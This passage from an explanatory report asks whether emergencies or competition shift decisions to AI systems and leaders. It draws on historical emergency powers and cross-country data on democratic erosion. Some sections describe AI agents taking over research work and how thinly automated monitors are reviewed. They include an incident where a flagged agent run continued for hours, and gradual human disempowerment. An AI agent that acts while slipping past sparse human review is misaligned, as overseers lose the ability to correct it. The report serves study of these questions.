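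The second crisis was WannaCry, ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. WannaCry locked files at over a third of the trusts that run services in England's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. Some trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not come early enough. The shutdowns show that people under threat sometimes abandon technology instead of relying on it, although these systems did not make decisions.

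After WannaCry, Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks and brought cyber risks into the work of its central emergency unit. The incident also helped governments agree that attacks on hospitals were unacceptable, but it led to few new international rules because no international body had the authority to make them.

Covid-19 is the study's example of failure. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million, yet the pandemic led to few lasting international arrangements for handling the next one. The World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, and governments competed for vaccines and blamed each other for the outbreak. In the Pandemic Agreement that countries later adopted, important commitments are missing or non-binding. This is a problem for the restraint view. But the failure was in cooperation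 between states, and a national government could still have restricted automated systems at home.

Three cases cannot show how often crises lead to restraint, particularly since Wilkinson and colleagues chose them for variety and none involved AI. They find that crises frequently produce some kind of governance, though not necessarily good governance, and that its quality depends on what governments have prepared. The financial crisis had the most favourable conditions because it harmed all the major powers, experts understood its cause, institutions already existed and officials could act quickly. An AI disaster that hurt one country and helped its rival would have few of these advantages.

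Wilkinson and colleagues concede that during a crisis, authority tends to concentrate and officials can bypass the usual vetoes, though they expect the concentration to be temporary. The crisis argument relies on the same weakening of checks. Wilkinson and colleagues also regard AI operating without enough human control as a real danger in any crisis, including one that AI did not cause. They propose that governments write emergency powers in advance, with defined triggers and court scrutiny. AI developers would also have to build in kill switches that shut a system down and circuit breakers that interrupt it when it produces dangerous output.

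The crisis argument's best answer to this is that rules may come too late. The Dodd-Frank Act became law in July 2010, about two years after the crisis that prompted it, while a ministry can switch on new software in a week. By the time the rules arrive, the ministry may depend on the system. A kill switch gives a government little control over a hospital or payroll system if stopping it would also stop treatment or wages. To make the switch usable, the government would have to keep enough trained staff to do the work by hand, an expense that is hard to justify in years when nothing goes wrong.

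### Competition hands over decisions anyway

On the competition view, focusing on crises is a distraction because firms and states can come under pressure to delegate without a pandemic or an invasion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over economies, states and culture through a long series of reasonable choices, even if no AI system seeks power. The pressure comes largely from the rivalry between firms and between states described in the previous section.

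In this account, people lose influence when institutions need them less. People control institutions explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also implicitly, because institutions depend on them. Governments have needed citizens' taxes, labour and military service, which has given them reasons to educate citizens and respond to their demands. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to today's oil states, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Such a state could still hold elections, but its government would lose less by ignoring the voters.

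Kulveit and colleagues share Forethought's worry about soldiers who can no longer refuse orders. But their scenario does not require a plotter, and the leader may lose influence too. Politicians might still sign the laws while relying on AI for advice on what to pass, how to draft it and what existing law means. They would resemble the manager from the first section, who signs everything but chooses only among options a system has prepared.

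Dependence on AI can even begin before the AI is in use. If people expect AI to take over a job, young workers have less reason to train for it and employers have less reason to teach it. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It makes the eventual handover harder to avoid, because fewer people can do the work. The crisis argument treats dependence as the result of an emergency, whereas here it builds up without one.

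Companies that develop AI provide the best current evidence of delegation without an outside shock. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe how these companies are passing their own research to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The study comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems and the tools that monitor them. It divides the "handoff" into three parts, which have advanced at different speeds:

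- *Doing the work.* By November 2026, AI had written more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday.
- *Reviewing the work.* Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and people look at about 50 of them. That is one flagged record in 2,000, and at most about one in a million of all records.
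- *Making decisions.* People still set the overall direction of research and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task after a general request, while people supervised it, corrected it and approved the results. In this report's terms, that is still mostly human approval, though some of the approval may be a formality.

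Pistillo and colleagues expect decisions to follow because people are becoming the slowest part of the process. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the slowest remaining stages limit how fast a whole process can run. Suppose a project has five stages, and each takes a person ten hours and a machine one hour. After the company automates *n* stages, the project takes

10 × (5 − *n*) + *n* = 50 − 9*n* hours.

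Automating the first stage cuts the total from 50 hours to 41, making the project about 1.2 times as fast. Automating the fifth cuts it from 14 hours to 5, making it 2.8 times as fast. Each step saves nine hours, but those hours are a growing share of what remains, so the pressure to automate is greatest for the last human decision. Delay matters more here because the work around the person has sped up, whereas in the previous section's calculation it mattered more because of a crisis. Anthropic reports that about 80 percent of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for human input. Without that waiting, and with nothing else changed, the sessions would take about a fifth as long.

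The arithmetic leaves out mistakes, and a company gains nothing by reaching the wrong decision 2.8 times as fast. This may be why people have kept the final decisions so far. AI companies are also an unusually favourable case for the competition view because they make the tools themselves, do most of their work in software and compete fiercely. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Apollo's study shows that delegation can move fast without an outside emergency, but it does not show that a hospital or a tax office would do the same.

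Even in this account, an emergency would make a difference. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At 50 a week, reviewers would need 100 weeks to clear them. They could work faster in an emergency, but perhaps not fast enough. The delay might push a company to let AI agents shut down other agents' work without waiting for a person, which would be a small-scale version of what the crisis argument describes. In a real incident at OpenAI, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues describe such an interval as temporary and unintentional handoff.

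Kulveit and colleagues also cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, which combines the two accounts. In this hypothesis, many small AI-related harms weaken a society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Ordinary competition would make the society vulnerable, and the crisis would determine when it broke down.

Competition explains less about organisations that have no competitors. Claimants cannot switch to a faster welfare office, and many ministries still use old procedures because nothing forces them to change. Kulveit and colleagues point to cost savings and rivalry between states, but both put weak and slow pressure on an office like this. An emergency could supply the pressure that firms get from their rivals. Timing also matters, because if a pandemic brings a handover forward by ten years, officials may have to use a system that nobody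 has tested properly and that parliament has not yet written rules for.

### Four points of disagreement

The three views disagree on four points. No source covers all four directly, so some of the predictions below are inferences from the sources' arguments.

| Point | Crisis argument | Leader view | Restraint view | Competition view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does emergency authority return? | Perhaps on paper, but decisions stay with systems that officials now depend on | Not if the leader no longer needs the people who could force its return | Usually, though reforms made in the crisis may last | It matters little, because people lose influence before and after the emergency |
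| Does threat make people accept machines, or only leaders? | Officials accept machines because the alternatives look worse, whether or not they like them | People accept leaders, who then bring in the machines | People trust machines less if machines caused the harm | Acceptance follows usefulness, with or without a threat |
| Does pressure move the right to decide, or only add tools? | It moves the right to decide to machines | It moves the right to decide to a few people, who use machines as tools | It moves the right to decide to regulators and technical experts | It moves the work first, then review, then decisions, at a pace set by rivals |
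| Does failure, or the end of the emergency, reverse the change? | Only where people can still do the work | Only if the leader agrees or others can still compel him | A visible failure can, if institutions are ready | Briefly at most, because rivals who continue gain an advantage |

The history of emergency powers is evidence about whether authority would be returned after a crisis, but if the leader view is right, the past may be a poor guide. Leaders who gave up emergency powers may have done so partly because they needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to keep cooperating. If automation removes that need, even a long record of returned powers would offer limited reassurance. If the crisis argument is right, the record could mislead for a different reason, because a president might give back every legal power while the software introduced under those powers kept running.

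A frightened public that supports its president more strongly might also accept an automated system because the president recommends it. Researchers would therefore have to ask about acceptance of machines and acceptance of leaders separately. An experiment could separate the two by varying who proposes the system and who would make the final decision. If support for the system rose only when a trusted leader proposed it, that would favour the leader view.

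It is harder to establish whether the right to decide has moved, because governments buy many tools in every emergency and a purchase is weak evidence of such a shift. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies list the decisions they reserve for people and report any case in which an AI agent made one anyway. A ministry could do the same. If its list became shorter during an emergency, the right to decide would have moved. If the ministry used more software but reserved the same decisions, that would suggest officials had only gained tools.

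Of the three views, restraint and competition make the most sharply opposed predictions about reversal. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Wilkinson and colleagues think rules can last if enough of the parties have reasons to keep them. The pauses AI companies announced in 2026 are an early test of this disagreement, though they test voluntary restraint rather than law. A better test of the crisis argument is a system that worked well enough in an emergency and caused no scandal, because nobody can then cite a failure as a reason to remove it.

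## Emergency powers in history and whether they were given back

If the crisis argument is right, control handed over in an emergency will be hard to recover. Governments have only recently been able to hand decisions to software, but they have handed them to dictators, ministers and generals for more than two thousand years. Five cases show how such authority was given back, or why it wasn't: the Roman dictatorship, Britain in the two world wars, Germany in 1933, President Eisenhower's advance permission to use nuclear weapons, and the United States after September 2001. These are famous cases, not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often governments give emergency powers back.

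### Rossiter's conditions

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), argued that democratic government is designed for peace and is often too slow for a great crisis. For a time, the government must have more power and the people fewer rights. He called this arrangement a constitutional dictatorship if its only purpose was to end the crisis and restore normal times, and he set eleven conditions for it:

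- *At the start.* The power must be necessary to preserve the state and its constitution. The people who will hold it must not be the ones who decide to create it. The government must provide in advance for its end.
- *While it lasts.* Every use needs a basis in law. The government should change no more than the crisis requires, and its measures should be temporary. It should include representatives of every group that wants to defend the constitution.
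- *At the end.* Officials must answer for what they did. The holders must not decide when the power ends. It must not outlast the crisis, and the return to earlier conditions must be as complete as possible.

Rossiter did not expect any government to meet all eleven of his criteria. Abraham Lincoln, whom he considered the greatest constitutional dictator, failed one by appointing himself. American presidents can also activate most of their emergency powers by proclaiming an emergency on their own. Rossiter thought executives usually ask for more power than they need and courts cannot stop them, so he relied on the legislature to restrain them and wanted it to keep sitting throughout a long crisis.

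A 2006 ruling by the Supreme Court of the Philippines suggests that Rossiter was a little too pessimistic about courts. President Arroyo had declared a national emergency, and the court held that she could do so but could not issue decrees or take over private utilities without Congress. However, she had already lifted the declaration when the court ruled. The judges also repeated the criticism that Rossiter's central term, "constitutional dictatorship," implies suspending the processes that make a government constitutional.

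A harder problem is that several of the conditions assume a crisis with a visible end. Slate (2023), in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, points out that nearly all theories of crisis government deal with a present or imminent threat and justify drastic measures by the public's approval afterwards. A government that acts on a forecast and prevents the disaster has no disaster to justify its measures and no obvious day on which to end them.

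### Rome

In the Roman republic, a consul named a dictator, usually at the Senate's request, for a particular task such as fighting a war. The dictator could hold power for six months at most, and convention required him to step down as soon as he finished the task. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, defeated an invading army and resigned after about two weeks. The story is partly legend, but it shows what Romans expected of a dictator.

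The Roman dictatorship fell out of use after 202 BC. Sulla revived it in 82 BC after winning a civil war. The law that appointed him let him remake the state and set no limit on his term. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could legally kill, but he resigned within about three years. Julius Caesar held his first dictatorship for eleven days in 49 BC, then took longer terms, including one of ten years, and became dictator for life early in 44 BC. Senators killed him that March. Rome abolished the office the same year, but his heir Augustus later ruled alone without the title.

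Sulla and Caesar commanded armies that looked to their general for rewards, so nobody in Rome could make them leave office, even though the six-month rule was as clear as it had been before. This fits the leader view, on which a leader gives back emergency power only while he still needs the people who could insist on its return.

### Britain

Parliament passed the Defence of the Realm Act on 8 August 1914, four days after Britain declared war. It let ministers make regulations for public safety and defence without passing a new law each time. They used these powers to censor the press, direct factories and shorten pub hours. The government fixed the legal end of the war at 31 August 1921, almost three years after the fighting stopped, and most of the regulations had ended by then.

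Some of the wartime controls moved into ordinary law. A 1921 licensing act kept the afternoon closing of pubs, which lasted in England and Wales until 1988. In 1920, Parliament also passed an Emergency Powers Act for use in peacetime, mainly against strikes. Rossiter admired this act because it defined the powers closely and limited them to a month. But it also gave the government permanent access to the kind of powers that Britain had tolerated only in war.

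In August 1939, Parliament passed a similar law days before the Second World War began. In May 1940, as German armies advanced through France, Parliament extended the law in one day to let the government direct people's labour and property. Parliament continued to sit, and a coalition governed. Rossiter thought that the Parliament of 1942 helped the war effort far more than that of 1917, and he saw this as evidence that a legislature can be useful in a crisis.

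The British government ended detention without trial in May 1945, and voters removed Winston Churchill from office in July. The main emergency acts lapsed in February 1946, but a new law had already extended many of the economic controls. Clothes rationing ended in March 1949, petrol rationing in May 1950, compulsory identity cards in February 1952 and meat rationing in July 1954.

Britain's nine years of postwar controls are weaker evidence of a grab for power than they seem, because food was still scarce. The government introduced bread rationing in 1946, which it had avoided during the war. Identity cards are stronger evidence, because the government had issued them for wartime national registration but the police came to demand them routinely from motorists. A motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his, and in 1951 judges criticised the practice. The government scrapped the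 cards the following year.

### Germany

Article 48, the emergency clause of Germany's 1919 constitution, let the president take "the measures necessary" to restore public order, including suspending seven basic rights, among them free speech and the inviolability of the home. The Reichstag, the elected parliament, could demand that he revoke the measures, but he could dissolve the Reichstag.

President Hindenburg dissolved the German parliament at the start of February 1933, two days after he made Adolf Hitler chancellor. When an arsonist burned down the Reichstag building on 27 February, no parliament was sitting to object to emergency measures. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended, until further notice, all seven of the rights that the constitution let him suspend in an emergency, and the police began to arrest Communists in large numbers.

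On 23 March 1933, a newly elected Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, with stormtroopers in the building and the Communist deputies in prison, in hiding or abroad. The act let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, even laws that departed from the constitution. On paper, it was to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government took office, and it protected the Reichstag, the upper house and the president's powers.

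The Enabling Act had a sunset clause, a provision that ends a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. The clause failed to limit Hitler's power because he controlled the Reichstag, which voted on renewal. He abolished the upper house in 1934 and took over the presidency when Hindenburg died that August. The Reichstag, which by then contained no opposition, renewed the act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by his own decree in 1943. The powers ended only with Germany's defeat.

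Rossiter blamed much of the abuse of Article 48 on the Reichstag's long absences and the article's loose wording. In his view, emergency powers that are too easy to use become the answer to every difficult problem. German presidents had relied heavily on the article before 1933, so a chancellor who wanted to rule by decree already had a precedent.

### Eisenhower's advance permission

In the 1950s, American officials feared that a Soviet attack could kill the president before he gave any order. Eisenhower therefore gave senior commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, a policy called predelegation. *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), from the National Security Archive, dates these decisions using records that the archive, a private research group, had persuaded the government to declassify.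 Eisenhower asked for a policy in March 1956, and later that year he authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and instructions to commanders in late 1959.

The commanders included the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the attacks that could trigger their permission to use nuclear weapons, including a submarine missile launch against the United States, a major assault on large American forces abroad, and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. The instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces abroad. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West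 Germany using only conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

Eisenhower spent more than a year tightening the language of the instructions. At a meeting in June 1958, he said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". According to the National Security Archive, he did not want commanders to pass the authority down without his approval, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe. Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

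Commanders faced further limits on using the weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* required that the nuclear attack be authenticated by an approved procedure and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff be out of reach. Under the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the commander had to warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. The authority lapsed as soon as anyone could contact the president or his stand-in.

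Any single use of the power was therefore temporary, but the arrangement had no end date. In January 1961, John F. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate who faced a large Russian military action might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in place, including during the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that predelegation was "not in the US interest". Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended updated instructions that were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's, and Lyndon Johnson approved them.

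Research by Bruce Blair of the Brookings Institution, cited by the National Security Archive, indicates that predelegation continued until at least the late 1980s. In 1998, unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of it still existed. It lasted partly because it was secret, so Congress and voters could not demand the return of a power they didn't know the president had given away.

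### The United States after September 2001

A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush signed the Authorization for Use of Military Force. It let him use force against whoever he determined had planned or aided the attacks, or had sheltered those responsible. Congress set no end date, and the law was still in force more than twenty years later. Successive presidents relied on it to fight groups that did not exist in 2001.

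The Patriot Act, signed on 26 October 2001, expanded the government's surveillance powers. In his column *Presidential Powers in Times of Emergency*, the former White House lawyer Dean (2002) complained that it was passed in haste and wrote that both parties had earlier rejected most of its contents. But Congress set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005.

After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring Patriot Act provisions permanent in March 2006. The other two covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from one phone to another and court orders for business records. Congress kept renewing them for limited periods. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency used the business records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The public learned of this only in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

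Both provisions lapsed on 1 June 2015. The next day, a new law restored them until December 2019 but ended the bulk collection of phone records. After one more extension, they lapsed again on 15 March 2020 and Congress did not renew them, although investigations already under way could continue. After more than 18 years, 2 of the 16 temporary powers had ended and 14 had become permanent.

William Quirk, who introduced a 2002 edition of Rossiter's book, recognized early that most of the eleven conditions depend on a return to normal government, but officials had announced from the beginning that the war on terrorism would last indefinitely.

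### What brought power back

| Case | Threat | Who gave what to whom | Speed | Main limits | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | War or disorder | A consul gave a dictator command of the state | Days | One task, six months | Nearly everything until Sulla; after Caesar, the republic did not recover |
| Britain | World war | Parliament let ministers rule by regulation | Four days in 1914; before the war in 1939 | Parliament sat; the acts were temporary | Political freedoms quickly, economic controls over years |
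| Germany | Fire, and claims of a Communist rising | The president suspended rights; parliament gave the cabinet its power to make laws | One day, then under four weeks | Expiry in 1937; protected institutions | Nothing until military defeat |
| Eisenhower | Attack with minutes of warning | The president gave commanders conditional use of nuclear weapons | Over three years | Authentication, secrecy, lapse on contact | Unknown; probably little before the 1990s |
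| United States | Terrorism | Congress gave the president powers of war and surveillance | One to seven weeks | Expiry dates on 16 provisions | Two of the 16; the authority to use force stayed |

How quickly power is handed over is a poor guide to whether it will be returned. Britain handed over power within days in 1914 and recovered most of it, while Eisenhower deliberated for more than three years over an arrangement that lasted for decades.

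Time limits work better, but only if someone independent of those holding the power decides whether to renew it. Congress could let the surveillance provisions lapse in 2020 by doing nothing, but it would have had to pass a new law to end the authorisation of force. The Enabling Act had a clearer expiry date than most of Britain's controls, but it failed Rossiter's condition that the people holding emergency power must not decide when it ends.

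### Higgs's ratchet

Even after a government gives up its emergency powers, it may remain larger than it would have been without the crisis. Robert Higgs, an economic historian, made this argument about the United States in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He described a ratchet with five stages: normal growth before the crisis, sudden expansion, a plateau, a partial retreat, and normal growth from a higher starting point.

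A government can quickly give up most of the power it gained in a war and still show a ratchet effect, in which its power stays higher than it would have been without the war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index of government power stands at 100 and grows by 2 percent a year. War lifts it to 250, and six years after the war began it has fallen back to 130. The government has given up 120 of the 150 points it gained, or four-fifths. But without the war the index would have reached only about 113 (100 × 1.02⁶), so the war has left it about 15 percent higher.

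The gap must also last. If the index grew by 2 percent a year after the war, it would stay 15 percent above the path without a war. If it grew by only 1 percent, the two paths would meet after about 15 years, and the war would have had no permanent effect. Higgs recognised that this condition was critical, but it makes the theory hard to test because nobody can observe how a government would have grown without the war.

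Higgs's theory concerns governments that take charge of new decisions, rather than those that only spend more on their existing tasks. For example, an army can hire more soldiers at whatever wage attracts them, or it can draft them. A draft shifts part of the cost to the draftees, and that part does not appear in the budget. Higgs suggested that governments in a crisis turn to commands such as the draft largely because commands hide the cost of policies that voters might otherwise reject.

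Some of the new powers then stay in place for two reasons. The first is that a crisis leaves behind agencies, court rulings and statutes, along with officials and clients who want them to continue. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War.

Higgs put more weight on beliefs. He argued that people who live under wartime controls learn that the disasters predicted by opponents of the controls did not happen. Officials get better at running the controls, some citizens build careers on them, and almost nobody learns how to improve the older way of doing things. He allowed that a crisis might also provoke a reaction against government, and thought only historical research could show which effect was larger. Critics reply that his account depends on his own view of what counts as government control, and that other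 explanations also fit the growth of government.

### Tests, and the retreat after 1945

In *War Making and State Making* (1985), Karen Rasler and William Thompson used long records of spending and tax revenue in Britain, France, Japan and the United States to test whether each war changed them temporarily or permanently. Wars among the leading powers mostly left permanent increases, while smaller wars mostly did not.

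This evidence supports the ratchet only for the largest crises. It also measures spending, while Higgs's claim is about authority. After a major war, a state pays veterans' pensions and interest on its debts for decades, which keeps spending high even if officials have given back every emergency power.

The United States gave up most of its wartime economic powers within two years of the end of World War II, though they were among the most extensive an American government had ever held. This is the best evidence against a strong version of the theory. Federal spending fell from over 40 percent of national output at the end of the war to about 11 percent in 1948, close to the level of 1940. President Truman closed the War Production Board, which had directed industry, within months of victory and ended most price controls in November 1946. The draft lapsed in March 1947.

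However, some wartime powers returned or never ended. Congress brought back the draft in 1948 as the Cold War began, and it continued until 1973. Income tax withholding from wages, which Congress introduced in 1943, is still in place. The answer also depends on the measure used. The Independent Institute reports that federal employment rose from 1.9 million in January 1950 to 3 million in June 2024, but the population more than doubled, so the number of federal employees per 1,000 people fell from about 13 to about 9. Yet few historians would say that the federal government decides less than it did in 1950.

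Historically, governments have often kept some of the emergency power they gained in large crises, though usually much less than they held at the peak. The powers they keep tend to be the ones officials found useful for other purposes.

### When the delegate is a machine

In all five cases, the emergency powers went to people. Most of them could be dismissed, prosecuted or outvoted, and they relied on others who could refuse their orders. An automated system cannot fear a trial or lose an election, but it would not necessarily be harder to remove, because people also have reasons to hold on to power.

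Caesar is the clearest example of a leader with a personal reason to keep power. By the usual account, he started a civil war partly because he expected his enemies to prosecute him once he gave up his command. Ordinary dispatch software has no such motive and will not use force to stay in control. A government can also set it to stop on a certain date unless somebody enters a new authorisation. In this respect, delegation to automated systems should be easier to reverse.

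But the officials who run the software, the clients who benefit from it and the company that supplies it may still want to keep it. In Higgs's account, a programme's officials and clients help to preserve it. The software could also hide costs, as the draft did. If it wrongly refuses a firm a permit, the firm bears the loss, which does not appear in the ministry's budget. Congress kept 14 of its 16 temporary surveillance powers because enough legislators wanted them, and replacing the analysts with software would not have changed those votes.

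People given emergency roles sometimes help end the emergency because they want to go home. Cincinnatus wanted to return to his farm, and in January 1946 thousands of American soldiers overseas demonstrated because the army was not sending them home fast enough. A wartime ministry also has to keep paying its clerks, which gives the treasury a reason to close it. Software has no wish to go home, and it may cost so little to run that the treasury has less reason to shut it down.

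The American economy could also return to market prices quickly because firms had set their own prices until a few years earlier. If software had set prices for twenty years, the loss of skills described earlier would have made Truman's order take much longer to work.

The power to refuse orders is a limited safeguard, since most German officials and soldiers obeyed in 1933 and afterwards. It still matters when instructions are ambiguous. Eisenhower worded his instructions carefully but still wanted a senior official to meet the commanders and make sure they understood the spirit as well as the letter. A commander could doubt an authenticated report of an attack and wait, while a machine with the same instructions would wait only if its designers had anticipated the reason for doubt.

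Predelegation is also the closest of the five cases to automation. Eisenhower wrote the conditions in advance, the authority took effect only when they were met, and he created it because there might be no time to ask the president. A president could relieve any of the commanders whenever he liked, but the arrangement survived changes of president and the doubts of a defence secretary because warning times stayed short and no president had found a substitute he trusted more. A kill switch on an automated system could go unused for the same reasons.

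## Cross-country evidence on emergencies and the concentration of power

Political scientists and economists have compared emergencies across dozens of countries because a few famous cases cannot show what usually happens. Most of their studies measure whether a country became less democratic, not whether a particular power went back to parliament. They cover who controls a government, whereas work on Higgs's ratchet effect covers how much a government does.

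### Sixty democracies, 1974–2016

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59 percent more likely to erode during a state of emergency than at other times.

Their measure of decline comes from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that asks more than 3,000 experts to assess the countries they know. The two researchers report in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) that V-Dem's data include 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. A few were sudden, as after a military coup, but in most, elected rulers gradually removed the limits on their own power.

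Lührmann and Rooney identified emergencies by combining two existing sources on formal declarations, so a government that ruled by decree without declaring an emergency would count as having none. They estimated how much more likely democratic decline was during an emergency, controlling for other factors that affect democracies, such as economic development and inequality. When an emergency coincided with a substantial decline, the democracy went on to collapse in 86 percent of cases. That figure covers only democracies that were already in decline, so it does not mean that 86 percent of emergencies end in collapse.

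The revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020), published in *Comparative Politics*, reports a larger increase, 75 percent. Both versions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so a larger sample or a longer period does not explain the change. The researchers most likely recoded some of the data or changed the statistical model while revising the paper. The 75 percent figure is the one to use, though the size of the gap suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on such choices.

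The gap looks smaller in absolute terms. Suppose a democracy without an emergency has a 4 percent chance of starting to decline in a given year (an invented figure). An emergency would raise that to about 6.4 percent on the first estimate and 7 percent on the second. On either estimate, most emergencies would pass without a decline.

### The selection problem

Governments that already want to weaken democracy may be more likely to declare emergencies. If so, emergencies would be correlated with democratic decline even if they did not cause it.

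An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Of 1,000 democracies, 200 have governments that want to weaken democracy, and 40 percent of those 200 decline. Of the other 800, 5 percent decline. Half of the governments that want to weaken democracy declare an emergency, compared with a quarter of the others. Declaring one does not change a democracy's chance of decline.

| Government | Declines under an emergency | Declines without one |
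|---|---|---|
| Wants to weaken democracy | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Has no such plans | 10 of 200 | 30 of 600 |
| All | 50 of 300 (16.7%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would find that decline was 67 percent more likely under an emergency, which falls between Lührmann and Rooney's two estimates. Their real result could have a different cause, but its size alone doesn't rule out the one shown here.

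Controlling for development and inequality helps only as far as these predict which governments have bad intentions. A rich and fairly equal country can still elect a leader who wants to stay in office permanently, and no statistical agency measures that intention. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged this problem in 2019, when they compared emergencies to a fever, which can be both a symptom of a serious illness and a further strain on the patient. The 2020 version dropped the fever comparison from its title and leans more towards treating emergencies as a cause of democratic decline. Its wording is still careful, saying that the evidence "strongly suggests" that emergencies bypass democratic processes in ways that "might inspire" decline.

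Turkey shows why it is hard to separate the effects of an emergency from a decline in democracy that was already under way. After soldiers attempted a coup in July 2016, President Erdoğan declared an emergency. According to Good Authority, his government then jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. It could hardly have done this so fast under ordinary law. But it had been increasing its control over the courts and the media for years before the coup attempt, so Turkish democracy would probably have declined somewhat even without the emergency.

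One way around the problem is to look at emergencies that leaders cannot cause, such as earthquakes, rather than those they can exaggerate, such as riots. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, compared emergencies by cause in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over domestic, man-made events were associated with a decline in democracy, while those declared after natural disasters were not.

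If emergency powers were themselves corrupting, emergencies declared over earthquakes should be about as dangerous to democracy as those over riots. Peltz's result is therefore evidence that selection accounts for part of the link, though not necessarily all of it. Emergencies declared over unrest tend to give governments powers to detain people and ban meetings, which are more useful against opponents than the power to requisition supplies. Unrest can also damage a democracy directly, whether or not the government declares an emergency.

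Peltz also found that abuse was less likely where a country had an independent high court, opposition parties able to investigate the government, and certain kinds of emergency provision. A government with bad intentions would presumably try to abuse its powers whatever institutions the country had, so this suggests that institutions can limit the damage. But leaders who plan to weaken democracy often take over the high court first, so a court that is still independent may be a sign that nobody has tried.

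### How the design of emergency rules affects their use

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied whether the wording of emergency rules matters. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, they coded 31 features of 351 past and present constitutions and built an index of how much extra power each gives the government. The constitutions fell into six families with similar rules, which makes comparison possible, something some legal scholars had doubted.

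Bjørnskov and Voigt's article *Emergencies* applies this approach to natural disasters. They found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive, the more people died in a disaster of a given severity. They had not expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that basic rights suffered more where declaring an emergency was easy.

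This seems to conflict with Peltz's finding that natural disasters leave democracy unharmed. The two may be compatible, since Peltz studied only consolidated democracies and measured the state of democracy, while Bjørnskov and Voigt also included autocracies and measured deaths and rights. A government could misuse an emergency for six months without changing elections or courts. Countries with badly run governments may also tend to write generous emergency clauses, in which case the clauses would not be what causes the deaths.

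Judging by deaths, giving the executive more freedom to act did not produce a better response in these data. This is a reason for caution about the crisis argument, which emphasizes speed.

Governments that abuse emergencies mostly do so without breaking the rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* covers 853 declarations and classifies 115 of them, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely to make unlawful declarations. Many of the lawful declarations were still harmful, because a leader with a friendly parliament can usually get what he wants lawfully.

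Some of the rules have become stricter over time. The share of emergency constitutions that required a second body to approve a declaration rose from 44 percent in 1950 to 56 percent in 2017. In 14 percent of cases the second body is the cabinet, which is a weaker check because the leader has often appointed its members. The share that both limited an emergency's length and required the legislature to approve any extension rose from a little under 19 percent in 1979 to the 35.9 percent mentioned earlier. Over a similar period, the share that banned dissolving the legislature during an emergency rose from 3.9 to 15 percent. Such a ban would have kept Germany's parliament sitting in February 1933, though it would not have changed how the members voted.

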